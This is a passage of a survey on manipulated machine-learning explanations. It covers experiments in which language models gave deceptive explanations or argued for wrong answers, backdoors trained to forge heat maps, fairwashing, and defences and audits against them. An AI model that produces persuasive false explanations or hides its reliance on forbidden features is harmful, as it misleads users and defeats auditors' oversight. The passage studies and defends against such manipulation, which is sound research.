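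## What manipulated explanations do to the people who read them

A false explanation does harm only if someone believes it or acts on it. Measures such as top-k overlap can't show whether anyone would, so researchers have to run experiments with people.

### Accurate summaries that hide a feature

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether the right summary could persuade people with legal training to accept a model they would otherwise reject. The model predicted whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime. The researchers first showed 47 law students the 37 features in a dataset of about 32,000 US defendants and asked which ones such a model should use. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender, and to include previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race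 and gender and left out the two features the students most wanted to include.

The model and three summaries of it all consisted of if-then rules. Of the 47 students, 41 saw either the model's own rules or one summary, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail and court history | Agreement with the model | Would deploy it |
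|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Included | Left out | 100% | 9% |
| First summary | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Second summary | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Third summary | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

With only about ten students in each group, the gap between 70% and 88% could easily be chance, but the gap between 9% and 88% is too large for that. The students' written reasons also mostly concerned whether race and gender appeared in the rules. All the students had read a warning that the rules showed correlations, not causes.

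The summaries could be both accurate and misleading because features are correlated. Suppose a model marks everyone in one racial group as risky and everyone else as safe. If 98% of that group and 2% of everyone else live in a certain district, the rule "people from this district are risky" agrees with the model 98% of the time. But the model doesn't use the district, so a defendant who moved away would still get the same decision.

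Lakkaraju and Bastani derive a limit on how much accuracy such a summary has to give up:

$$L(E_+, B) \le L(E, B) + 2\epsilon_R + \epsilon_A.$$

Here $L$ is the share of cases in which two sets of decisions differ, $B$ is the model, $E$ is its best summary, and $E_+$ is a summary that leaves out the prohibited features. $\epsilon_R$ is the disagreement between $B$ and the best imitation of $B$ that doesn't use those features. $\epsilon_A$ is the extra disagreement from also keeping those features out of the summary of that imitation. If $L(E,B)$, $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_A$ are each 1%, the misleading summary $E_+$ disagrees with the model at most 4% of the time. A user who checks only for agreement would probably accept it.

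The remaining six students used an interactive tool that could show how the model treated defendants of different races or genders, and only one of them trusted the model. This is encouraging, but six people are too few to show how well the tool works, and the tool helps only readers who think to ask about the hidden feature.

### Wrong labels with supporting explanations

An attacker can also report a false prediction and supply an explanation to match. Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, tried this with film reviews that a neural network had classified as positive or negative. Grad-CAM highlighted the words that supported the label. In randomly chosen cases, the researchers reversed the label and highlighted the words that supported the reversed one. They recruited 200 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept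 the 140 who had not rushed or given the same answer throughout. Each person judged 25 reviews.

Participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the label was correct. The average was 3.74 for honest labels and 3.58 for reversed ones, a statistically significant but small difference. The network was only 87% accurate, so some honest labels were wrong and some reversed ones right, but correcting for this would widen the gap only to about 0.22. Schneider and colleagues don't report what share of the reversed labels people caught, and the detection accuracy of over 80% in their abstract is for software.

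It is unclear how much the highlighted words contributed. The whole review was on the screen, and the tone of a film review is usually easy to judge, so many participants may not have read closely. The experiment also had no group that saw reversed labels without an explanation.

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of AI verdicts with and without explanations. In the experiment, 589 people in the US each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI system's verdict, and could then revise their rating. About half of the participants saw only "true" or "false". The others also read a short explanation by GPT-3, an early large language model. According to one false headline, Planned Parenthood, a US provider of reproductive health care, had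 announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation supported this claim by describing a nationwide bus tour.

A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. The explanation therefore increased the verdict's effect by a little over 40%, but most of the combined effect came from the verdict.

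Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. Someone who already doubts a false headline has little to revise when the AI system agrees that it is false, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that false arguments are more convincing.

The researchers checked the explanations' facts and logic themselves, and at least one check seems to have failed. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), a preprint by the same team, also covers trivia. It counts the statement that an aircraft's black box is black as true, and the correct explanation, that the box is orange, as deceptive. The headline results don't include this item.

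### Arguments for wrong answers

Newer language models can argue at greater length and respond to objections. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how well this persuades people who already know the right answer. In one experiment, 420 psychology undergraduates answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then received advice on five of them. The last was the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the advice was always wrong.

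When the advice only stated the wrong answer, 17% of students switched to it, compared with 42% when GPT-4.5 argued for it in a chat of up to five minutes. A chat gives a model more chances to persuade than a single explanation would, so the 25-point gap probably overstates the effect of adding an explanation alone. The instructions also differed. Students who saw only the statement knew it came from an experimental AI assistant, while the others were told only about "an advisor".

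Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested single explanations in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave high school graduates, 25 in each of five conditions, problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that were too hard for most of them. Each participant saw eight answers from a language model, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for correctly judging which were right. The acceptance rates for wrong answers below follow from the paper's published figures.

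| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 54% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 51% |
| Arguments for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, but their results only partly support this. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points but of wrong answers by only 4, and showing the full reasoning didn't increase acceptance of wrong answers at all. Participants judged only about 100 wrong answers in each condition, so even a difference of 10 points could be due to chance.

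*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 320 online participants predicted people's incomes or students' exam results with help from GPT-4o. Participants followed the model's predictions more often when a neutrally worded explanation came with them, but their accuracy didn't change. An exploratory analysis suggests this was because much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. The explanations were not designed to mislead, so an attacker would not need to write anything unusual to benefit from the effect.

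Explanations can also help people notice errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. People who saw only the AI system's prediction recovered from its errors 27.5% of the time. Explanations by a language model led to the highest recovery rate of any condition, though still below 50%. They also raised overall accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%, above the model's own 60%. An LSAT question, unlike a news headline or a hard physics problem, usually contains everything needed to check an argument about it.

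### Which styles and readers

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, studied an attacker who can't change an AI system's answer but can rewrite the explanation, for instance by tampering with the software between a financial assistant and the customer's screen. With over 200 participants, they varied the reasoning, evidence, tone and layout of explanations. People trusted wrong answers with persuasive explanations almost as much as right answers with honest ones. (This comparison doesn't show how much they would have trusted the wrong answers without any explanation.)

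The most effective explanations imitated experts by citing sources or statistics, keeping a neutral tone and reasoning in a way that suited the subject. Exaggeration seems to work less well. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, reliance tapered off when the explanations' style was extremely persuasive, and people took longer to decide. In the headline experiment, belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when a deceptive explanation didn't support its conclusion than when it did. That difference is about as large as the average increase in belief from explanations. Faulty logic made no clear difference for true headlines.

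Flattery may be an exception to the advantage of a neutral tone. Jones and colleagues found that it was the strategy most associated with successful persuasion, but they studied conversations, and the association doesn't prove that flattery caused the success.

Fan and colleagues found that manipulated explanations misled people more if they were younger, had less formal education or already trusted AI. The explanations also misled people more on harder tasks, and more in medicine and business than in mathematics and law. In the chat experiments, students who scored high on a measure of how much they enjoy thinking resisted persuasion best. But in the headline experiment, a test of people's ability to reject an intuitive wrong answer didn't predict who would resist deceptive explanations.

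Danry and colleagues found that people who considered themselves well informed about a false headline's topic believed the headline slightly more after a deceptive explanation. They suggest overconfidence as a cause. The finding is exploratory and concerns self-rated knowledge, so it doesn't contradict the apparent benefit of education.

### Feedback and opposing arguments

Telling people whether a model's advice was right helps them learn when to trust it. In the experiment with 420 students, half learned the correct answer after each question. Among those who chatted with the model and got this feedback, 21% accepted its wrong final recommendation when its four earlier ones had all been wrong, and 67% did when they had all been right. Without feedback, the figures were 48% and 38%, a difference that could be due to chance.

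An attacker can build trust with honest advice, then mislead people on the decision that matters. The 67% had correctly learned that the model was reliable, which made the one false argument more effective. Fan and colleagues likewise found that runs of honest explanations restored trust after participants had detected an attack.

Feedback also doesn't show users why an adviser is wrong. In an earlier experiment by Jones and colleagues, students who received feedback recognised that a consistently wrong AI adviser was unreliable. But they thought honest mistakes were about as likely as deliberate deception, although the researchers had instructed the adviser to mislead them. A user who mistakes an attack for a malfunction may stop using the system without reporting the problem.

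In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people accepted 47% of wrong answers when shown arguments on both sides, the lowest rate in the experiment, compared with 54% when shown the answer alone. That gap is small enough to be due to chance. Even if the benefit is real, an attacker who controls the explanation has no reason to include good counterarguments, so a separate system would have to supply them.

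### From test participants to professionals

None of these experiments tested practising clinicians, loan officers or auditors. The law students come closest, because deciding whether to approve a model resembles an auditor's job. They all had at least some familiarity with bail decisions, which may have made the misleading summary more convincing because it matched their idea of a good model.

Professionals may be harder to fool when an explanation contradicts something they know well. In the first two experiments by Jones and colleagues, the more confident students had been in an answer, the less likely they were to change it. Professionals also face consequences for mistakes, while most online participants can lose at most a small bonus.

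Other differences make professionals more vulnerable. In the headline and exam experiments, participants had good reason to be suspicious because about half of the AI answers were wrong, whereas a system in daily use is usually right. Professionals also get slower and less complete feedback. A loan officer may wait months to learn that a borrower has defaulted, and never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

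These experiments used rules, highlighted words and written arguments, not forged heat maps on medical scans. We therefore also can't tell from them how often a misplaced heat map would lead a doctor to biopsy healthy tissue.

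## Making models and explanation methods harder to manipulate

A defender can change the explanation method, the model, or both. Baniecki and Biecek describe an open debate about which works better, but the best choice depends partly on who the defender is. A hospital that trains its own model can retrain it so that small changes to a scan no longer alter the heat map. An auditor who distrusts the model's owner can't retrain the model, so they need an explanation method that is harder to manipulate.

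### Smoothing the explanation

The function that returns the larger of two numbers passes all the importance from one to the other at a kink. Rounding off the kink gives

$$f_\beta(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta(x_1 - x_2)}\right).$$

The gradient for $x_1$ is now $1/(1 + e^{-\beta(x_1 - x_2)})$, and the gradient for $x_2$ is 1 minus that value. At $\beta = 10$, moving the input from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00) changes the gradient only from about (0.525, 0.475) to (0.475, 0.525). The ranking still reverses, but the two scores are nearly equal in both cases, which fairly reflects the nearly equal inputs.

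Smoothing makes the explanation less faithful to the original function, because it now describes $f_\beta$ instead. At (1.00, 0.90), a small change in $x_2$ has no effect on the larger number, yet the smoothed gradient with $\beta = 10$ gives $x_2$ 27% of the importance. With $\beta = 1$, $x_2$ gets the same 27% even at (1, 0). Smoothing also changes the output. At (1.00, 0.99), the original function returns 1.00, while the smoothed function returns 1.06 for $\beta = 10$ and 1.69 for $\beta = 1$.

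Dombrowski and colleagues avoid wrong predictions by using the smoothed network only for explanations and the original network for predictions. They found that a $\beta$ of around 1 worked well. When they lowered $\beta$ for manipulated images, the original heat maps came back under all six explanation methods they had attacked. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed explanation instead. They tested this too, and found that smoothing made the attack harder but didn't rule it out. The forged maps matched their targets less closely than before, and the changes to the images were about as large or larger.

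SmoothGrad has a similar effect because it averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input. In the example with two numbers, each noisy copy has a gradient of either (1, 0) or (0, 1), so the first entry of the average is the share of copies in which $x_1$ is larger. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each number gives (0.528, 0.472), almost the same as with $\beta = 10$. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the two methods match exactly for a one-layer network with a suitable kind of noise, and found that the maps also looked alike for deeper networks.

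However, SmoothGrad needs 10 to 50 passes through the network, while softplus needs one. Its average also varies randomly between runs. With 50 copies, the first score in the example would typically change by about 0.07, which is enough to reverse the ranking without any attacker. Neither method protects against an attacker who controls the training, since the backdoor attacks in the Karlsruhe experiments succeeded again once the attacker had trained against SmoothGrad.

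A smoothed network can also behave very differently from the original. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) replaced ReLU with a smoother function in an already trained ResNet50 classifier. Its accuracy on a ten-class set of photographs fell from 77% to 10%, no better than guessing. A vision transformer's accuracy fell less, from 67% to 59%. Their smoothing may have been stronger than Dombrowski's, and users of Dombrowski's method would still get the original network's predictions. But if the smoothed network is only guessing, even a stable explanation of it reveals little about the network that made the prediction.

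### Combining several explanations

An attack designed for one explanation method often fails on others, so a defender can average the results of several methods. If an attack changes only one of $m$ heat maps, the average changes by $1/m$ as much. Baniecki and Biecek show a case in which an attack forged the heat map of one gradient-based method but affected the average of three other methods much less.

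Averaging helps less when one method's errors are much larger than the others'. For the two nearly equal numbers, SHAP's scores are nearly tied while the gradient's flip completely, so their average goes from about (0.75, 0.25) to (0.25, 0.75). This swing is half as large as the gradient's alone, but the ranking still reverses.

The defender can also choose an explanation method at random for each query, so the attacker can't know in advance which one will be used. Both defences make the attack harder, but sometimes only slightly. Noppel reports that when a backdoor was trained to fool three explanation methods at once while preserving predictions, the model still classified 80% to 81% of triggered images correctly, compared with 82% to 89% when the backdoor targeted a single method.

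### Removing the part that real data can't test

Tangent-space projection is a defense against dishonest model owners. It comes from the same researchers as the example of the bank that hid its model's reliance on gender by adding a term that is zero for every real applicant. The term changed the gradient for gender, income and taxes from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −1000).

Real applicants differ from each other in only two ways. They can differ in gender, or in income with taxes rising by 0.4 for each unit of income. The projection keeps only the part of the gradient that lies in these directions. For income and taxes, this means

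$$\begin{pmatrix} h_{\text{income}} \\ h_{\text{taxes}} \end{pmatrix}_{\text{new}} = \frac{h_{\text{income}} + 0.4\,h_{\text{taxes}}}{1 + 0.4^2} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both versions of the bank's formula now have the same explanation, (0.9, 0.086, 0.034), and gender dominates it. The bank can't change this without changing how its decisions differ between real people. Noppel notes that the projection depends only on the dataset, so in principle, unlike smoothing, it also works against altered models.

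Like the conditional version of SHAP, the projection has the drawback of giving taxes some of the credit although the original formula never used them. It also requires an accurate estimate of how the features are related. If the auditor estimates the link between income and taxes as 0.401 instead of 0.4, the altered formula's explanation becomes (0.9, −0.78, −0.31). A bank that expected the audit could exploit this error by adding ten times as much of the extra term, which would give income a score of −8.5 and again hide the role of gender. A test with a made-up applicant could still catch the manipulation. For images, the auditor has to estimate many relationships at once, all of them more complex than a tax rate.

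### Training a smoother model

A model's owner can instead reduce the curvature that makes explanations jump. The usual approach adds a penalty $\Omega$ to the training objective:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\,\Omega\big].$$

One choice for $\Omega$ is the size of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives with respect to the input. Noppel explains that this size, added up along a path between two inputs, limits how much the gradient can change between them. But the Hessian has more than 22 billion entries for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, so researchers approximate it or penalise only its largest eigenvalue, which measures the greatest curvature. Penalising large weights also helps, because the weights limit how large the Hessian can be.

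Other penalties compare the explanations of neighbouring inputs directly:

- The Cosine Robust Criterion (CRC) compares the gradient at an image with the gradient at a randomly altered copy, in both direction and length.
- Adversarial Training on Explanations (ATEX) makes the model's output closer to a flat plane around each image. Despite its name, it does not train on attacks.
- Robust Attribution Regularization (RAR) looks for the worst nearby image and penalises the difference in explanation there.

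Stability alone is a poor measure of success here too, because a model that gave every image the same heat map would incur no penalty. Noppel therefore also measures how much the explanations of unaltered images differ from the original model's. Earlier work on this kind of training had not measured this.

Mehrpanah and colleagues compared several approaches by searching for the small input change that most rotated the gradient explanation while changing the prediction little. Their sensitivity score is roughly the distance between the two explanations after scaling each to length 1. A score of 0.61 corresponds to a rotation of about 36 degrees, and 0.10 to about 6 degrees.

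| Training | ResNet50 accuracy | ResNet50 sensitivity | Transformer accuracy | Transformer sensitivity | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 | None |
| Smooth units from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 | None |
| Smooth units swapped in afterwards | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 | None |
| Explicit penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 | About 4 times the training time |
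| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 | One more pass forward and back |
| Higher learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 | None |

The explicit penalty gave the best accuracy. Its name in the paper suggests that it penalises curvature, but the formula penalises the size of the input gradient. The last row is the most surprising, because Mehrpanah and colleagues got nearly the same accuracy and stability by changing only the learning rate, which sets how much each training step adjusts the weights.

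Training with a high learning rate takes large steps that overshoot narrow valleys in the error surface, so it tends to settle in wide, flat ones. The researchers prove that flatness with respect to the weights carries over to lower curvature with respect to the input, which the gradient explanation depends on. The proof assumes that training has nearly converged and that a ratio involving the network's internal signals and weights does not fall as the learning rate rises. They call the effect implicit regularisation because the objective contains no penalty.

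The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the higher learning rate. The paper lists the learning rate as a tuned setting for every method except ordinary training, so some of the improvement over that baseline may just come from tuning, both for the higher learning rate and for the other methods in the table. The main experiments also used a small dataset and trained every network from scratch, so it is unclear how much a higher learning rate would help someone who adapts a large pretrained model.

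A higher learning rate can even make explanations based on attention less stable. In a standard transformer, the attention that one image patch pays to all the others adds up to 1. A higher learning rate allows more of that attention to fall on a single patch, and an attacker can then shift more of it to another patch than if it had to stay spread out. Mehrpanah and colleagues restored the benefit of a higher learning rate by removing the rule that attention adds up to 1, but this worked only with some activation functions, and the changed network can't reuse existing pretrained weights.

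### Training on attacks

Adversarial training is the best-known defence for predictions. At each step, the owner attacks the current model and then trains it to give the right label anyway:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big].$$

An explanation-aware version changes both halves. The attack also tries to forge the heat map, and the training objective gains a term

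$$\lambda\,\text{dist}\big(h_\theta(x + \delta),\; h_{\text{original}}(x)\big),$$

which pulls the attacked image's explanation back towards the one that the original model gave for the clean image.

Noppel's dissertation tests whether the extra effort is worthwhile. It compares three ordinary methods (PGD-AT, TRADES and MART) with an explanation-aware extension of each, and with RAR, CRC and ATEX. The tests used Grad-CAM on small CIFAR-10 networks. The attacker knew the defended model, could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, and had 500 steps for each image. Some attacks aimed to produce a heat map showing a large square, and seven people's judgements set the threshold for counting a forgery as successful.

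When the attacker tried to forge the square without changing the label, all three ordinary methods kept the success rate at 0%, although their training had never involved explanations. Their heat maps for clean images also stayed close to the original model's. RAR and the extended PGD-AT were designed to protect explanations, but they let at least 98% of the forgeries through even after training on this attack. CRC and ATEX also failed, while the extended TRADES kept the success rate to at most 3%.

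Noppel does not settle on a reason, but his results suggest one. The same forgery had success rates of at most 2% against explanation-aware models trained on attacks that change the label. An attack that preserves the label pushes the image towards its correct class, so training on it does not teach a model to resist a change of class. Perhaps learning to resist such changes makes Grad-CAM's explanations more stable.

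Models trained to resist a forged explanation map covering the left half of the picture were equally resistant to one covering the right half, so the owner doesn't have to guess which false explanation an attacker will want.

The ordinary methods took 91 to 96 seconds per round of training, compared with 120 for CRC, 589 to 612 for RAR and the extensions of the ordinary methods, and 757 for ATEX. This difference in training time also made the comparison uneven. The ordinary methods had ten rounds of training, the explanation-aware ones had three to six, and the settings for ATEX came from a different network. The extensions kept more accuracy on clean images, but explanation-aware training still lowered accuracy by about 5 to 21 percentage points, from a starting level of more than 91%.

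These results don't show that ordinary adversarial training protects every kind of explanation. In Mehrpanah's table, it reduced the sensitivity of the ResNet50's gradients only from 0.61 to 0.21. That training used a weaker attack, and gradients are less stable than Grad-CAM's coarse maps to begin with. It still makes sense for a model owner who uses Grad-CAM to try ordinary adversarial training first.

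### What certificates guarantee

A model that withstands every known attack may fail against a better one. Certified robustness is a proof that no change up to a stated size can alter the explanation by more than a stated amount.

The simplest certificate uses the regions of a ReLU network in which the gradient is constant. Every unit switches on or off at a flat border, so the distance from an input to the nearest border is

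$$r = \min_j \frac{|z_j(x)|}{\|\nabla z_j(x)\|_2},$$

where $z_j$ is the signal entering unit $j$. Within this distance, the input gradient is guaranteed to stay exactly the same. The radius differs for every input. For the function that returns the larger of two numbers, it is 0.35 at (1.00, 0.50) but only 0.007 at (1.00, 0.99). The certificate shows how fragile an explanation is without making it any sturdier, and Noppel points out that it covers only the gradient.

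**Randomised smoothing** works with far more methods. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee for classifiers that decide by a vote over many noisy copies of the input. If an attacker shifts the image slightly, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, but the old and new clouds still mostly overlap. The vote therefore can't change much. If a share $p$ of the copies gave some answer before the shift, the share afterwards is at least

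$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The answer keeps its majority as long as the change is smaller than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

Levine, Singla and Feizi applied this to heat maps in 2019. Their method computes the gradient for many noisy copies of the input, simplifies each map so that only the strongest pixels count, and averages the results. Suppose one pixel averages 0.9 and another 0.4, with $\sigma = 0.15$ and an attacker limited to a change of length 0.10. The first can fall to 0.73 and the second can rise to 0.66, so the attacker can't reverse their order. A pixel that started at 0.5 could reach 0.75 and overtake the first. Counting the pixels that can't be displaced gives a guaranteed top-k overlap, such as at least 60% of the top k pixels staying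 in the top k. The defender chooses how large a change to guard against, and the guaranteed overlap shrinks as that change grows.

A single percentage doesn't tell a radiologist which part of the map to trust. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, therefore certify each pixel separately. They make 100 noisy copies of an image, compute a heat map for each, and mark the top K% of pixels. A pixel counts as important if it is in the top K% for more than 75% of noisy copies, and as unimportant if it is outside for more than 75%. Otherwise the method abstains. The radius is the same for every certified pixel:

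$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.75) = 0.15 \times 0.674 \approx 0.10.$$

The guarantee, with 99.9% confidence, is that no change shorter than 0.10 can turn a certified pixel from important to unimportant or the reverse.

This is a very small change. According to Cohen and his co-authors, a change of length 1.0 can alter one pixel by 255 brightness levels or 1,000 pixels by 8. At a length of 0.10, an attacker could alter 1,000 pixels by less than one level. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, changing every value by one level, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, has a length of 1.5. An attack that uses the common limit of 8 levels everywhere has a length of about 12. These certificates therefore don't cover the attacks on heat maps described earlier if those attacks change every value by the maximum allowed. More noise would allow a larger radius, but fewer pixels would then qualify.

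Anani and colleagues tested 12 explanation methods on five ImageNet classifiers, using 100 images that two of the classifiers had recognised with high confidence. In pixel-level maps, the input gradient and integrated gradients had almost no certified pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation did much better, and RISE, which hides random parts of the picture and records the effect on the output, did best. Coarser maps from the network's last layers were more robust for every method.

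A high share of certified pixels doesn't make a map informative. At the last layer of one network, the input gradient had one of the highest certification rates because it produced almost the same grid pattern for every image. A test for this problem used four pictures arranged in a square and measured whether the pixels certified as important fell on the correct picture. The gradient did no better than chance, while RISE, occlusion and relevance propagation were nearly perfect when K was 10%. The share of certified pixels is especially uninformative when K is small. If a method produced pure noise, each pixel would be outside the top 5% about 95% of the time, so the procedure would certify the entire map as unimportant.

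The certificates also don't check whether the model itself has been manipulated. An owner could train a model whose heat maps always highlight the border of the picture, and those maps would receive excellent certificates. Certification also requires computing at least 100 explanations for each image, which is a lot for a method like RISE that already needs many queries for one explanation.

### When stability helps the attacker

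Noppel sorts definitions of robustness by two choices. One is which pairs of inputs to compare: all pairs, nearby pairs, or only pairs with the same predicted class. The other is how similar their explanations have to be. They may have to be identical, or differ by at most a fixed amount, or satisfy

$$\text{dist}\big(h(x), h(\tilde{x})\big) \le K\,\text{dist}(x, \tilde{x}),$$

so that closer inputs have closer explanations.

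Some definitions of robust explanations imply others. If the explanations of any two nearby inputs differ by at most $K$ times the distance between the inputs, then inputs within a distance $r$ of each other have explanations that differ by at most $Kr$. But a limit on how much explanations differ doesn't guarantee that such a $K$ exists. For example, the gradients of the function that returns the larger of two numbers are never more than 1.41 apart, but no value of $K$ works because the gradient jumps where the two numbers are equal. If the function is smoothed with $\beta = 10$, $K = 5$ is enough. A few definitions are too strict to be useful, such as one that requires the same explanation for every image of a class.

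A certificate for one input also doesn't cover every input. The region of constant gradient around (1.00, 0.50) is fairly large, but it shrinks to zero as the two numbers approach each other, so no single radius works for every input. Noppel shows that similar geometric obstacles can arise for more general definitions, however much computing power the defender has.

The more serious difficulty is that attackers want different things, and a requirement that stops one can help another.

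| Requirement | Attack it prevents | Attack it leaves open or helps |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby inputs with the same label have similar explanations | Prediction-preserving | Any attack that changes the label |
| All nearby inputs have similar explanations | Prediction-preserving and dual | Explanation-preserving |
| The explanation changes whenever the label does | Explanation-preserving | Dual attacks that accept any different explanation |

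The second requirement helps an attacker who wants a wrong label with a normal-looking heat map, although it seems the safest. In Noppel's adversarial training, the explanation-aware models trained on dual attacks still gave the wrong label for 64% to 74% of attacked images, while their heat maps hardly changed, even though the attacker was trying to change them. A radiologist who treated a strange heat map as a warning sign would have been better off with the less stable model. The third requirement restores the warning but helps an attacker who wants to make the explanation useless.

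One way out is to specify what the explanation must show after an attack, and not merely whether it should change. Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, do this for a particular kind of text classifier. The classifier makes many copies of a text, hides all but a random 20% of the words in each, and decides by majority vote. A word's importance is its share of the credit for the winning votes:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{k}\,\Pr\big(\text{word } i \text{ is visible and the copy votes for the winning label}\big),$$

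where $k$ is the number of visible words.

An attacker who changes one word can affect only the copies in which that word is visible, so the votes that reverse the decision tend to reveal which word was changed. Suppose a text has 50 words, each visible in 20% of copies, and the original label leads by 55% to 45%. To reverse the result, the attacker has to switch at least 5% of all copies. Switching that minimum raises support for the new label by 25 percentage points among the copies that show the altered word. Among the copies that show any other given word, the same switched votes raise support by less than 5 points on average.

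Wang and Jia turn this into a guarantee. If an attacker alters at most $T$ words and this changes the label, at least a stated number of the altered words will be among the $e$ highest-scored ones, with 99% confidence. The guaranteed share of altered words falls as $T$ grows and rises as the user looks at more of the list. The guarantee doesn't identify which of the listed words the attacker altered, and it doesn't apply if the label stays the same.

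In tests with a backdoor in film reviews, EnsembleSHAP's five highest-scored words included 89% of the trigger words on average, compared with 49% for Shapley values. The comparison favours EnsembleSHAP, because the researchers computed the Shapley values for the underlying model and not for the voting system, which would have taken far more computation. EnsembleSHAP adds only about 0.03 seconds because it reuses the classifier's existing votes. Most of the computation goes into the voting, which uses 1,000 copies of each text in the ordinary tests and 10,000 for the certificates.

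## Checking explanations supplied by a party with a reason to mislead

A bank that refuses someone a loan usually controls both the model and the explanation. If the decision was discriminatory, the bank has a reason to hide that. Most of the defences in the previous section don't help the applicant, who can't retrain the model or choose the explanation method. The applicant, or an auditor acting for them, has to judge the explanation from whatever the bank lets them see.

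The bank can also mislead people without tampering with its model, by using a different model as the explanation. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) introduced software that produces many short lists of if-then rules. Each list imitates a discriminatory model, but the software penalises lists that treat two groups differently. The bank then picks the list that suits it. On US census data, the original model predicted high incomes for men and women at rates 13 percentage points apart. The chosen rules agreed with the model in 90.8% of cases, but their gap was only 5.8 points. Gender fell from the second most influential feature to the least influential. The method worked less well on criminal records from Florida, where the chosen rules agreed with the model in only 74.8% of cases.

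A single decision is easier to justify. The software examined 2,634 women in the census data who had received the unfavourable prediction. For each one, it found rules that gave the same prediction and treated men and women with similar records equally.

### What one explanation can reveal

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares a company that hides the real reason for its decisions to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but blames their shoes. Suppose a lender refuses everyone over 60, and tells a 62-year-old that her savings of 10 thousand were too low. She can confirm that she has 10 thousand and that the lender refused her. Both facts fit the explanation, so she has no evidence against it.

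Le Merrer and Trédan prove that for any applicant, there is a rule that ignores age and gives the decision she received. Half of all possible yes-or-no rules that ignore age give that decision, because each rule that refuses her has an exact opposite that approves her. She therefore can't detect the substitution from a single explanation, however carefully she studies it.

Suppose a lender refuses someone a loan and says the reason was their savings. If a 49-year-old with the same savings and an application identical except for age gets the loan, then savings can't have been the whole reason. Le Merrer and Trédan call two such applicants an incoherent pair. Every model that uses a forbidden feature has at least one such pair among its possible inputs, but an auditor might have to search all those inputs to find one.

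To estimate the cost of a search, they trained 30 small neural networks on the German Credit data. They then swapped sensitive features between real applicants and counted how often the prediction changed. If it changes for a share $p$ of pairs, the number of pairs an auditor needs for a 99% chance of finding at least one change is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

| Feature swapped | Predictions that changed | Pairs for 99% confidence | Pairs for 99.9% confidence |
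|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 1,704 | 2,555 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 | 490 |
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 | 368 |
| Foreign worker | 2.27% | 201 | 301 |
| All four | 4.25% | 107 | 160 |

(The paper gives the figures in the last column as those for 99% confidence, and exchanges the ones for age and employment, but they match the formula for 99.9%.)

A regulator could send a few hundred queries, but an applicant could not, and the company could limit queries or block whoever sends them. The auditor also has to invent most of the pairs of applicants, since real people rarely differ in only one respect. A dishonest company might recognise the invented pairs as a test and answer them differently, as in Slack's attack on LIME and SHAP.

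The experiment measured how often the networks' predictions depended on sensitive features, and it didn't involve any false explanations. An auditor can test for this dependence without asking for an explanation.

### Comparing many explanations

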